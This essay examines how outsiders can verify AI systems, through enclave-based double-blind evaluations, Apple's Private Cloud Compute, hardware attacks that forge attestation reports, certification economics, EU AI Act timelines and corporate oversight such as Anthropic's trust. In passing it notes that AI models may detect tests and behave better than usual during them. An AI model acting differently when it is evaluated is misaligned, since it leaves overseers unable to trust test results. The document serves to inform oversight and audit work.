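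People who test the most advanced AI models face the same choice, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Developers rarely hand over the weights, so evaluators usually send the developer their questions and rely on its promise not to keep them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) argues that such promises may not be enough, because test questions can get into training data by accident. It cites 2024 research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models examined.

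### How an enclave shows what it is running

A secure enclave is a part of a computer's processor and memory that the hardware seals off, so that even the company running the computer should not be able to read what is inside. The pharmacist and the supplier could both put their secrets into one, but first they would want to know what the software inside will do with them. Attestation is cryptographic proof, issued by the hardware, of which software is running. If the supplier put its drafting system in an enclave on a cloud company's server, it would work roughly like this:

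1. The server starts the enclave, and the processor creates a new key with which it encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The cloud company never has this key.
2. As each layer of software loads, the layer before it computes a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character. Engineers call this measurement.
3. The processor puts the hashes in a report and signs it with a private key, which it derives from secret numbers that the manufacturer built into the chip. The report also includes a random number that the pharmacist's laptop has just sent, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
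4. The laptop checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the values she expects.
5. If everything matches, the laptop sends her records, encrypted so that only this enclave can read them. The supplier makes the same checks before it sends the weights. If one hash is wrong, neither side sends anything.

Large AI models run mostly on graphics chips, so the protection has to cover those too. An Nvidia Blackwell graphics chip issues its own attestation report and releases the session keys only after the checks succeed, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

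The pharmacist also needs a trustworthy source for the hashes she expects. A hash can show that two copies of a program are identical, but it can't show what the program does. If the source code is public and always produces exactly the same file, any expert can read the code, rebuild the program and compute the hash. The pharmacist doesn't have to do this herself, and one honest expert who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitute. The experts should also check that the program can't send her records elsewhere, because the chip would also attest to a program that emailed them to the supplier.

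She still has to trust the chip maker to keep its keys secret and to write sound firmware, the lowest layer of software, which outsiders usually can't inspect. She also has to trust the cloud company to stop people from tampering with the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that chip makers have given up some resistance to physical attack to make enclaves faster, which leaves the cloud company to guard the hardware.

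### The double-blind test of Gemini

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that two outside evaluators, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, had tested one of its models in an enclave. AVERI is a non-profit whose staff include Miles Brundage, the lead author of the plan for auditing AI companies. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see their questions or the model's answers.

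The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was no longer new, as Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July of the previous year. AVERI's questions came from a reserve kept by MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, and no model had ever processed them. They covered subjects such as chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's institute used its own private questions about harmful content in a local context.

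The enclave ran on Google's cloud, with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 graphics chip. PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined, managed the exchange. It runs code only after both sides have approved it. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers to their questions and graded them.

It is hard to approve code that is secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, provided the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list. The list could include adding two tables of numbers, but not opening a network connection. The evaluator can then be fairly sure, without learning how the model works, that the hidden code can't send the questions anywhere.

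The pilot did not fully manage this. Nobody outside Google could check all of the code, because Google would first have had to rewrite Gemini's software using only public components, which the team judged too large a job. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Trask and colleagues also acknowledge that outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, and that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. The table lists who had to do each job honestly for the evaluators' questions to stay secret.

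| Job | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Protect the chips' secret keys and write sound firmware | Intel and Nvidia |
| Guard the server against physical tampering | Google |
| Provide an operating system that leaks nothing | Google |
| Provide model software that leaks nothing | Google |
| Sign and verify the attestation report | Google |
| Manage the exchange and approval of code | OpenMined |

Google was also the company the evaluators wanted to hide their questions from. The pilot therefore gave them strong protection against an accidental leak, such as an engineer's log ending up in next year's training data, but much weaker protection against Google deliberately reading the questions. Protection against accidents is still useful, because they are probably more common. An evaluator worried about a deliberate leak should ask for a different company's cloud and an independent service to check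 the report.

The technical report doesn't give safety scores, the number of questions or the price. Readers can learn from it how to run such a test, but not how safe Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is. It cites a 2023 Nvidia figure of less than 5% for the computing overhead. This is plausible, since *πCreds* (2026) also reports that many language models slow down very little in an enclave. The main burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

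The method had taken years to develop. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute rehearsed it in 2024 with material that was already public. They used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five rows of a biology dataset. Trask and colleagues have not yet extended the method to the largest current models, which need many machines working together.

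A hospital may find another use for enclaves more practical. In August 2026, Google Cloud and MLCommons launched a service that tests medical AI on patients' data without exposing the data or the model's code (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*). With a similar service, the outside pharmacist could test the drafting system on real records that several hospitals could not show the supplier.

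### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has used attestation in a consumer product since 2024. When a request is too demanding for the AI on an iPhone, iPad or Mac, the device sends it to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers. Apple promises that the servers use the request only to answer it and then delete it, and that even Apple's own staff can't read it.

Other companies make similar promises, but customers usually cannot check them. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company lets outsiders check its promise. Apple publishes all the software it runs on these servers and records the hashes in a public log, from which it cannot remove an entry without leaving evidence. Before a device sends a request, it gets an attestation report from the server, and it encrypts the request only for servers whose software hashes appear in the log.

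Apple left out the remote login that administrators normally use to repair servers, because they could also use it to read people's requests. Each request passes through another company's relay, which hides the device's internet address. This makes it hard for someone who has broken into one server to steer a particular person's requests to it.

Researchers can run the server software for Apple's Private Cloud Compute on a Mac, modify it and look for leaks. Apple offers up to $1 million for a serious flaw, according to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. The reward gives outsiders a reason to do work that almost no iPhone owner could do.

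The owners' trust can be partly warranted even if they have never heard of the log, because their devices check it for them. If Apple switched to unlisted software, the devices would stop sending requests and people would notice that a feature had stopped working. For the first release of its rival service, Private AI Compute, Google relied instead on an outside review, on which ten consultants from NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days. The review excluded the underlying platform, which uses AMD's enclave technology. Google said it planned to add more attestation later. The consultants may have examined the rest more deeply than any phone could, but users can't tell from the report whether Google has changed the software since.

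Apple's log also has a gap, because Apple can take up to 90 days to publish a version after logging it. Harmful software could therefore handle requests for almost three months before outsiders could examine it. Apple could not later deny having used that version, which should discourage it from running harmful software, but people's requests would already have leaked.

Apple also publishes the source code for only some components. flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a critical blog post, objects that outsiders cannot rebuild the software from source to confirm that it matches what the servers run. The objection is fair, but researchers can still study the finished programs and match them to the log. This is slower than reading source code, and a well-hidden flaw is easier to miss.

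The same post criticises Apple for no longer controlling all the hardware. In June 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's cloud, where it runs on Nvidia graphics chips, Intel processors and a Google security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the most sensitive components there need attestation from at least two independent vendors, and Apple keeps a permanent record of every machine. Requiring two vendors is sensible, because a flaw in one company's chip should not be enough to forge an attestation report. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) explain in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple also built open-source software for the host computers so that outsiders could inspect it. Apple was still phasing in the full protections that summer.

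### Flaws in the hardware

Researchers keep finding ways to defeat enclaves. Late in 2025, one team broke the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia with a small device that an attacker fits to a server's memory (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). In September 2026, a month after Google DeepMind announced its pilot, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker could use another cheap device to forge attestation reports on the Intel technology that the pilot used. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers flaws in AMD's version, one of which also lets attackers forge reports.

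Someone who steals the key that signs the reports can run any software and forge a report saying it is the approved version. A forged report is worse than an ordinary leak because everyone who relies on it thinks they have proof.

Chip makers generally do not promise to prevent attacks that need a device in the server. A stranger on the internet can't carry out these attacks, but the cloud company's staff have physical access to the server. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company and a chip maker would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees. These attacks weaken that argument, because a dishonest cloud company might be able to break the guarantees alone. This matters most when the cloud company is also the party that should not see the data, as in the Gemini pilot.

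The connection to an enclave can be insecure even if the chip works. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that a user's device could check a genuine server and then send its data to a different one without detecting the switch. None of the seven ways they tested of tying the attestation report to the connection prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The flaw affected the system Meta uses to run AI on WhatsApp messages.

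The software in an enclave can also have ordinary bugs. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the firm's audit of the same system found 28 problems. Eight were serious enough that an attacker might have bypassed the privacy protections. For example, the servers loaded some settings after the measurement, so an attacker could have used those settings to run extra code while the attestation report still looked valid.

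Enclaves still make data harder to steal. An engineer with the right password might be able to copy the pharmacist's records in a minute if there were no enclave, but with one, somebody may have to tamper with a server in a guarded building or exploit a flaw before the chip maker fixes it. Enclaves also need regular maintenance. Google Cloud recorded a flaw in Intel's firmware in February 2026 and another affecting AMD's technology in April. A careful user should refuse any report from a chip with outdated firmware, just as she would refuse one with the wrong hash.

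### Zero-knowledge proofs and signed files

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. The supplier could publish a short code that commits it to one set of weights. With each draft, it could send a proof that those weights produced that draft from that patient's record. The hospital could check the proof without seeing the weights, and neither of them would have to trust a chip maker. But the supplier would still see the patient's record, so this would not keep the pharmacist's test cases secret.

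These proofs take a lot of computing. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A graphics chip can do the run in about a second. The proof was under 200 kilobytes and took a few seconds to check. Newer methods have probably reduced the proving time, but an enclave that adds a few per cent of overhead is still much more practical for everyday use.

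Occasional checks may be practical. If a proof took 15 minutes per discharge sheet, proofs for 200 of the hospital's 20,000 sheets a year would take 50 hours of computing. If the hospital picked those sheets at random after receiving them, a supplier that secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of all sheets would almost certainly fail at least one check.

If the hospital downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, it can use a method that needs much less computation. The developer computes a hash of each model file and signs the list with its private key. Before loading the model, the hospital's computer recomputes the hashes and checks the signature to detect files that were damaged or swapped in transit. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a free tool for this. The check takes seconds or minutes because the computer only reads the files once.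 The check can't show which model a company runs on its own servers.

### What secret tests can't settle

Attestation could let the hospital confirm that the supplier is still running version 4.2 of the drafting system, the only version the supplier's claim covers. With an enclave, the hospital could set its computers to send records only to that version. But someone at the hospital would then have to approve every update, including an urgent repair at night.

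But version 4.2 could run exactly as attested and still leave out warnings, and no chip can verify that a nurse read the draft. Even a completely secret benchmark may be a poor predictor of how a system performs on a ward, and a model that detects the test may behave better than usual.

Secrecy can also make a bad test harder to spot. If the pharmacist marks a correct dose as wrong, the supplier can't point out the mistake, because it never sees the question or the answer. Other pharmacists can't judge whether her invented patients resemble real ones. In an ordinary audit, the company can correct factual errors in the draft findings, but a double-blind test mostly prevents this.

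A developer may also choose which model to submit and which results to publish. Trask and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which one leading laboratory tried 27 private versions of a model on a popular public ranking and then published the top scorer. An enclave would not prevent this, but the evaluator could by publishing the result of every run. To show that customers get the model that passed, the developer could publish a hash of its weights and have its public servers attest to the same hash.

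To deal with the secrecy problem, the pharmacist could write 350 records and, after the test, publish 50 chosen at random, along with the system's drafts and her marks. The supplier could then dispute her marking, and other pharmacists could judge whether the cases were realistic. She would still have 300 unseen records for testing the next version.

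## Can a certificate tell buyers which systems deserve trust?

The outside pharmacist's tests take weeks, and a small clinic that wants the same drafting system lacks the resources to repeat them. A certificate is a third party's statement that a system or organisation meets a published standard. It lets many buyers rely on one examination, but it helps them only if it is much harder for makers of bad systems to get than for makers of good ones.

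### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know more about quality than buyers. His example was used cars, including the bad ones Americans call lemons. Papakonstantinou and colleagues apply his argument to AI. An example with invented numbers shows how it works.

Suppose half the drafting systems on sale are good and half are bad. A good one is worth 100 to a hospital and costs 80 to make, while a bad one is worth 40 and costs 20. Hospitals can't tell them apart, so they offer the average value:

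½ × 100 + ½ × 40 = 70.

At that price, a maker of good systems loses 10 on every sale, so it leaves the market. Hospitals then realise that only bad systems remain and offer 40. Nobody can buy a good system any more, although every hospital would pay more than one costs to make.

Suppose somebody now offers a certificate. If hospitals believe it, a certified system sells for 100 and an uncertified one for 40. Good makers would pay up to 20 for the certificate, their margin at the higher price. Bad makers would pay up to 60, the difference between the two prices. The certificate therefore restores the market if it costs good makers at most 20 and bad makers more than 60. If bad makers can get it for 10, they will all get it, and certified systems will be the same mixture as before. Hospitals will then go back to offering 70, and the good makers will leave again.

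Certifiers usually charge the makers of good and bad systems the same fee, so only the examination can make a certificate cost more for a bad system. Say each attempt costs 15, good systems always pass, and bad ones pass one time in five. The maker of a bad system would need five attempts on average, costing 75 in total, and wouldn't bother. If bad systems passed half the time, it would expect to pay only 30 and would apply. So an examination can pass some bad systems and still deter their makers from applying, as long as they can't shop around for an easier examiner.

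Examinations that consist mostly of reading documents are probably becoming less reliable. A careless company once had to spend months writing policies and risk assessments to look respectable, but AI can now draft them in an afternoon. This saves careful companies money too, but a certificate no longer helps buyers tell careful companies from careless ones once both can get it easily.

### What the main schemes examine

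Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten instruments for governing AI, from UNESCO's recommendation to companies' own toolkits, and scored each as "strong", "partial" or "none" on several dimensions. None of the ten scored "strong" on real-world impact, and none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. Only the Swiss Digital Trust Label scored "strong" as a signal to buyers.

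The scores are the researchers' own judgements, based on published documents. The Digital Trust Council, which published the paper, advocates certification, so it has an interest in finding a gap that a new certificate could fill. The table shows four of the ten instruments, plus AIUC-1, which the paper did not score.

| Scheme | What it examines | Who examines it | Score for real-world impact |
|---|---|---|---|
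| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | A certification body | None |
| EU conformity assessment | Whether a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements | Often the developer itself | Partial |
| AIUC-1 | How an AI agent behaves under attack, and the controls around it | An auditor and the scheme's owner | Not scored |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Ethical aspects of a system, such as bias, privacy and transparency | An outside assessor | Partial |
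| Digital Trust Label | A digital service's security, data protection, reliability and fairness to users | An outside auditor | Partial |

The Digital Trust Label is the only one of these aimed at consumers. Its high score as a signal means buyers can recognise and use it, but experiments have not yet shown whether the systems people trust because of a label deserve that trust.

ISO, the international standards organisation, describes **ISO/IEC 42001** as the first international standard for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation handles its AI. A certified supplier should have a procedure for dealing with reports of missing warnings, but the certificate doesn't show how many drafts are missing a warning. In principle, a supplier could follow its procedures and still sell a system that makes harmful errors in 20 of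 every 1,000 drafts, if it had assessed that risk and decided to accept it.

A certificate may also cover less than a buyer assumes. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* calls the standard's concept of an organisation "quite flexible" when answering whether a company can certify a single department. The hospital should therefore check that the certificate covers the team that builds its drafting system. Since July 2025, a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for certification bodies, which should make their work more consistent.

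**EU conformity assessment.** The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to show that they meet its requirements, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this duty, citing late standards and delays in setting up assessment arrangements in member states. For uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, the duty now starts on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, it starts on 2 August 2028.

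A high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date is exempt from these rules until its design changes significantly. If it is meant for public authorities, its developer and users must comply by 2 August 2030. A supplier could therefore sell an old design for years without an assessment.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out other parts of the Act that do apply, including bans on certain practices, rules for general-purpose models, and a duty to support staff in learning about AI. A ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent took effect on 2 December 2026. A hospital cannot learn from any of these provisions whether a drafting system gets doses right.

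Even after 2027, many high-risk systems will have no outside examination. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, developers will assess their own systems for most of the uses the Act lists, including hiring. They check their quality management, technical documentation and design process, as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* shows. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, known as a notified body, unless the developer has fully applied the official standards. Medical devices follow their existing procedure, so a European hospital's drafting system might get an outside assessment if the law treats it as a medical device.

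A dishonest developer can complete a self-assessment with little effort or expense at the time. Self-assessments can still work as a signal if authorities later check enough of them and the fines are large, but nobody can judge whether this will happen before the duties begin.

The first official standard, EN 18286, became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Authorities will presume that a developer who follows it meets the Act's requirement for quality management. This gives developers a clearer route to compliance. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the bodies that wrote the standard, overstates its effect by declaring that it "changes everything". The standard applies to every sector and deals with how a developer manages quality, so a hospital can't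 learn from it how often a system gets doses wrong.

**AIUC-1** is a scheme for AI agents from the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC). It has 51 requirements, with technical tests at least every quarter and a yearly review of each supplier's controls, according to *axigetik*, a listing by Cabahu, a firm that helps companies prepare for certification. Sensiba, which is provisionally accredited to audit for the scheme, reports that auditors also inspect the agent's code, settings and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of hostile prompts before certification.

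Although both firms profit from the scheme, an agent's behaviour under attack is harder to fake than a policy document. But an agent could resist 3,000 attempts to make it reveal patients' records and still leave the blood-thinner warning out of a routine discharge sheet.

The scheme's structure also has weaknesses. Zeltser, a security specialist, points out that AIUC accredits the auditors itself, whereas outside bodies accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. The supplier chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. However, AIUC runs the technical tests itself, so a supplier can't look for a more lenient tester.

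### Seals that misled people

Website seals from the 2000s provide the clearest evidence that a certificate can mislead buyers. The best known came from TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) compared sites' certifications with their ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically checked websites for dangers.

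*Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* summarises a study of more than 500,000 popular sites. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The difference remained among complex commercial sites. Most certified sites were fine, but the seal should have made a visitor who knew nothing else about a site slightly more wary.

This is what we would expect from the lemons argument when a certificate is too easy to get. A dubious shop gains much more from a seal than an honest, well-known one, so it is keener to apply. Edelman (2006) also noted that certifiers earn money for each seal they issue and nothing for turning an applicant away. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, he contrasts TRUSTe's seal with BBBOnline's, which had somewhat stricter requirements.

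TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. It also said its standards covered consumer privacy, so SiteAdvisor could have marked down a site for something else even if the site had kept its privacy promises. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which is another reason to treat his conclusion with some caution. But few shoppers would have understood the seal so narrowly, and a site that improves before certification may still be worse than the average site without a seal.

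A more recent case involves SOC 2, a data-security examination that ends in an auditor's report, which companies show to customers much as they would a certificate. In March 2026, an anonymous group called DeepDelver published *Delve*, which accused a start-up of the same name of faking evidence for its customers' audits and writing the auditors' conclusions for them. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the start-up, which used AI to speed up SOC 2 work, had told the magazine in January that it had more than 1,000 customers.

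Delve denies the accusations and describes its templates as only a starting point. According to Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning*, 493 of 494 leaked reports were essentially the same document, down to the grammatical errors. All 259 reports that covered a period, rather than a single date, stated that there had been no security incidents. By the rule of three, 259 clean reports are plausible if fewer than about 1 in 86 such companies has an incident serious enough to report, which may be true of small start-ups. Cyber Matters therefore goes too far when it compares the odds to winning a lottery. The nearly identical documents are more troubling, because an auditor who had examined 493 companies should have found differences between them.

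LiteLLM, an AI project and Delve customer, was hit by malware the same month. TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM, an AI project hit by malware* (2026) points out that SOC 2 is supposed to cover policies on the outside software a company depends on, but that malware can get through anyway. The attack therefore doesn't prove that LiteLLM's certification was worthless. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications could themselves be liable, which may include Delve's customers if the accusations against it are true.

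### Certifying outcomes

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certificates to cover what happens when people use a system. They compare an AI system to a car, which buyers trust because of how it performs in tests and on the road as well as how it was built. A certifier would examine the whole system in its setting and ask for evidence of benefit as well as safety. For the drafting system, that evidence might be that fewer patients return to hospital because they took the wrong dose.

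The certificate would have tiers. A supplier could reach the lowest with records that many responsible organisations already keep, and would need stronger evidence for each higher tier. LEED, a rating scheme for green buildings, works this way and has four tiers.

This idea is attractive because good results are hard to fake. A bad maker can buy a convincing risk policy, but to halve the number of wrong doses it usually has to improve the system. But nobody has yet shown that such a scheme works for AI. The paper's argument is based on buildings, medicine and data security, where people can often agree more easily on what to measure.

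Cost is the most obvious objection. The paper replies that leading AI laboratories already have test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which a certifier would only have to standardise and verify. This is reasonable for a laboratory, but a company that sells discharge software has much less of this evidence. Rechecking 3,000 signed sheets would cost $200,000 at the outside pharmacist's rate, and the result would cover one hospital and might not hold at another, as happened with the Epic sepsis model.

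The paper recommends evidence from real use over test results because AI models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. But organisations can also game evidence from real use. A hospital, for example, could use the system only for simple cases or check less carefully for mistakes. The certifier would therefore have to define in advance what counts as a harmful error and choose the sample of cases itself, as a good auditor does.

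A third objection is capture, where the certifier comes to serve the industry it is supposed to check. The paper's remedies include public-interest governance, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and regular reviews of whether certifiers reach the same verdict. The reviews look most useful, because someone could send the same flawed system to several certifiers and see which ones pass it. But the paper doesn't settle who would pay the certifiers, and the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests this could matter a great deal.

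Some people would prefer to leave the job to the law, which has democratic authority and can punish. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that certificates can operate while lawmakers catch up. The EU's sixteen-month postponement supports their argument but also weakens it slightly, because late standards helped cause the delay and private certifiers need good standards too. Law and certification can also be combined. In June 2026 Connecticut passed a law creating a pilot programme in which independent organisations assess AI systems against goals set by the state.

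Certificates make no difference if buyers ignore them and choose on price. The paper proposes writing them into purchasing rules, as happened with SOC 2. No law required SOC 2, but it spread as large companies began to demand it from suppliers. DQS, which sells certification, reports in *ISO 42001 Explained* that customers increasingly ask AI suppliers for documented governance too.

The accusations against Delve suggest that purchasing rules can spread a weak certificate as effectively as a strong one. A supplier that needs a report by Friday to win a contract may not care much whether its security has improved. The more contracts depend on a certificate, the more a bad supplier will pay for an easy way to get it.

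### What to demand in the contract

A buyer can use a certificate as a starting point and ask for the evidence behind it.

| What the supplier shows | What the hospital can require |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The scope statement, naming the product and teams it covers, and the body that accredited the certifier |
| SOC 2 report | The full report, including every failed check and what the auditor did to test each control |
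| AIUC-1 certificate | The version and settings of the agent tested, the latest quarterly results, and what the supplier left out |
| EU declaration of conformity | The name of whoever did the assessment, and the test results for each group of patients |

The hospital could go further and ask for a refund if the system turns out to be bad. Suppose good systems make 5 harmful errors in every 1,000 drafts and bad ones make 20. After the purchase, an independent pharmacist checks 300 drafts chosen at random, and the supplier returns the full price if she finds four or more harmful errors. About 85% of bad systems would fail this check, but so would about 7% of good ones, through bad luck.

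In the lemons example, a good maker that sold its system for 100 with a refund promise would expect to pay back about 7 and still earn about 13 after costs. A bad maker would expect to pay back 85 and keep 15, which is less than the 40 it could get by admitting that its system was a cheap one, so it would have no reason to offer the refund. The promise separates good makers from bad ones as a strict certificate would, but the hospital doesn't have to trust a certifier.

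The hospital would gain from finding errors, so it and the supplier should choose the pharmacist together and define a harmful error before she starts. A supplier that might go bankrupt should deposit the money with a third party until she has finished. Her check would take 100 hours, which makes sense for a large contract but not for a small clinic's. But if several hospitals used the same clause and published the results, the clinic could see which suppliers had accepted it and how many had to pay.

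## Who inside the organisation answers for the system?

A refund clause protects the hospital only if somebody there orders the check, reads the result and has the authority to return the system. Often nobody does. The IT department bought the drafting system, the nurses sign the drafts, and the medical director signed the published claim, so after an accident each of them can sincerely believe that someone else was responsible for the decision.

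### Assigning the roles

An organisation that wants somebody to answer for an AI system needs one named owner, who can delay its launch or stop it without asking anyone whose targets depend on it. The people who check the system should not report to the team that builds or runs it, and they need a way to reach the board without going through the managers they criticise. Somebody also has to record each decision, including any advice the owner rejected.

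Older fields have similar rules. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve told banks to expose their statistical models to "effective challenge", which it said depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. The NHS in England requires hospitals that introduce health software to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician.

| Role | Who at the hospital | Powers | Protection against pressure |
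|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Medical director | Approves, limits or withdraws the system | Gets no bonus for the money it saves |
| Stop on the ward | Senior nurse on each shift | Switches it off until morning | Needs no permission, and faces no penalty for a false alarm |
| Reviewers | Chief pharmacist and her staff | Plant errors and recheck signed sheets | Report to the board's safety committee, not to IT |
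| Record keeper | Board secretary | Files each decision, the evidence and any objections | Nobody can edit an entry afterwards |
| Route to the board | An outside director who chairs the safety committee | Hears the chief pharmacist every quarter and can call an urgent meeting | Managers leave the room |

The medical director has reasons to keep the system running, but she is the only person in the table who can bring back the staff who would replace it. The hospital can reduce this conflict of interest by making suspension the default. If staff miss more than a tenth of the planted errors, the limit set in the safety case, the hospital switches the system off the next morning, and she has to sign a written reason to turn it on again.

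Suppose the pharmacists plant 40 errors a month. Staff who catch 95% of errors on average would trigger this rule by chance about once every 20 months, which the hospital can probably accept. Staff whose average had fallen to 70% would trigger it almost every month.

### When the owner can't stop the system

Now suppose the medical director is formally responsible for the system, but the decision to switch it off belongs to the chief operating officer, who has promised the board shorter waits for beds. In November, staff catch only 70% of the planted errors. The medical director asks for a suspension, and the chief operating officer asks for another month of data. At 5.5 harmful errors per 1,000 drafts, nearly three patients will go home with an uncaught harmful error during that month, compared with about one every two months when staff caught 95%.

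If one of those patients is badly hurt, an inquiry will find the medical director's name on the claim, even though she tried to stop the system. Her successor may conclude it is safer not to ask for the test results.

There is a reasonable case against letting one cautious person stop the system. Tired nurses who write sheets by hand make mistakes too, and those mistakes never appear in the drafting system's figures. An owner who is blamed for the software's errors, but not for errors made without it, will stop the system too readily. The pharmacists should recheck some handwritten sheets as well, so she can compare the risk of using the system with the risk of stopping it.

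### The teams that Microsoft and Meta closed

Managers can abolish roles like these when they become inconvenient. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its entire ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. The team had about 30 people in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven. An executive told staff at the time that the company's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules, and said its total spending on responsible AI was growing.

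Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, according to The Information, and moved most of its members to the group that builds generative AI. Business Insider had earlier reported that the team had little autonomy and that its proposals went through long negotiations before anyone acted on them.

Neither closure proves that products became less safe. Meta said it would keep investing in safe AI. A specialist who works beside the engineers may well hear about a problem sooner than one in a separate department, but that specialist reports to someone who wants to launch the product. An organisation could get both benefits by putting advisers in product teams and giving the power to block a launch to someone outside those teams.

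It isn't clear that either team could have blocked a launch, so the companies may have lost only the teams' advice. The hospital could make its own reviewers harder to remove by writing their role into the board's rules, so that abolishing the role would require a recorded vote.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has written oversight into its legal structure, which makes the oversight harder to abolish. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed ahead of its public share offering, describes the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors.

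Another special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Ordinary investors therefore can't vote out the board if a safety decision costs them money. The founders' share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it, but the trust's share has no expiry date, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

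The trust's power is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that under the filing the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could urge the directors they had elected to object. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them, and the new directors could try to win a board vote to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This might work over several weeks, but the trustees might have only a day. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to bring such a release to the board.

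Vacancies can weaken the trust further. In early October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, counted three directors elected by the trust, three elected by shareholders and one seat that the trust had not filled since May. With the board split evenly, the chief executive could generally break a tie. The trust could restore its majority by filling the seat, but until then it had less control than its formal powers suggest. Neither the trust's founding agreement nor a related voting agreement was public at that point, so outsiders could not check what else might bind the trustees.

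How well the trust works also depends on who the trustees are. Lichtenberg lists the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist, with a fifth seat vacant. They may be good at asking hard questions, but none is best known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to be good at general governance rather than at AI safety. He also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. That power would protect the company from reckless trustees, but the people the trust is meant to restrain could also use it.

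Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee of the kind requested in the White House accord. Its members are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Because of the trust's power over the board, Anthropic is exempt from some stock exchange rules on independence. The company has used this exemption to put its president, the chief executive's sister, on the board's nominating committee.

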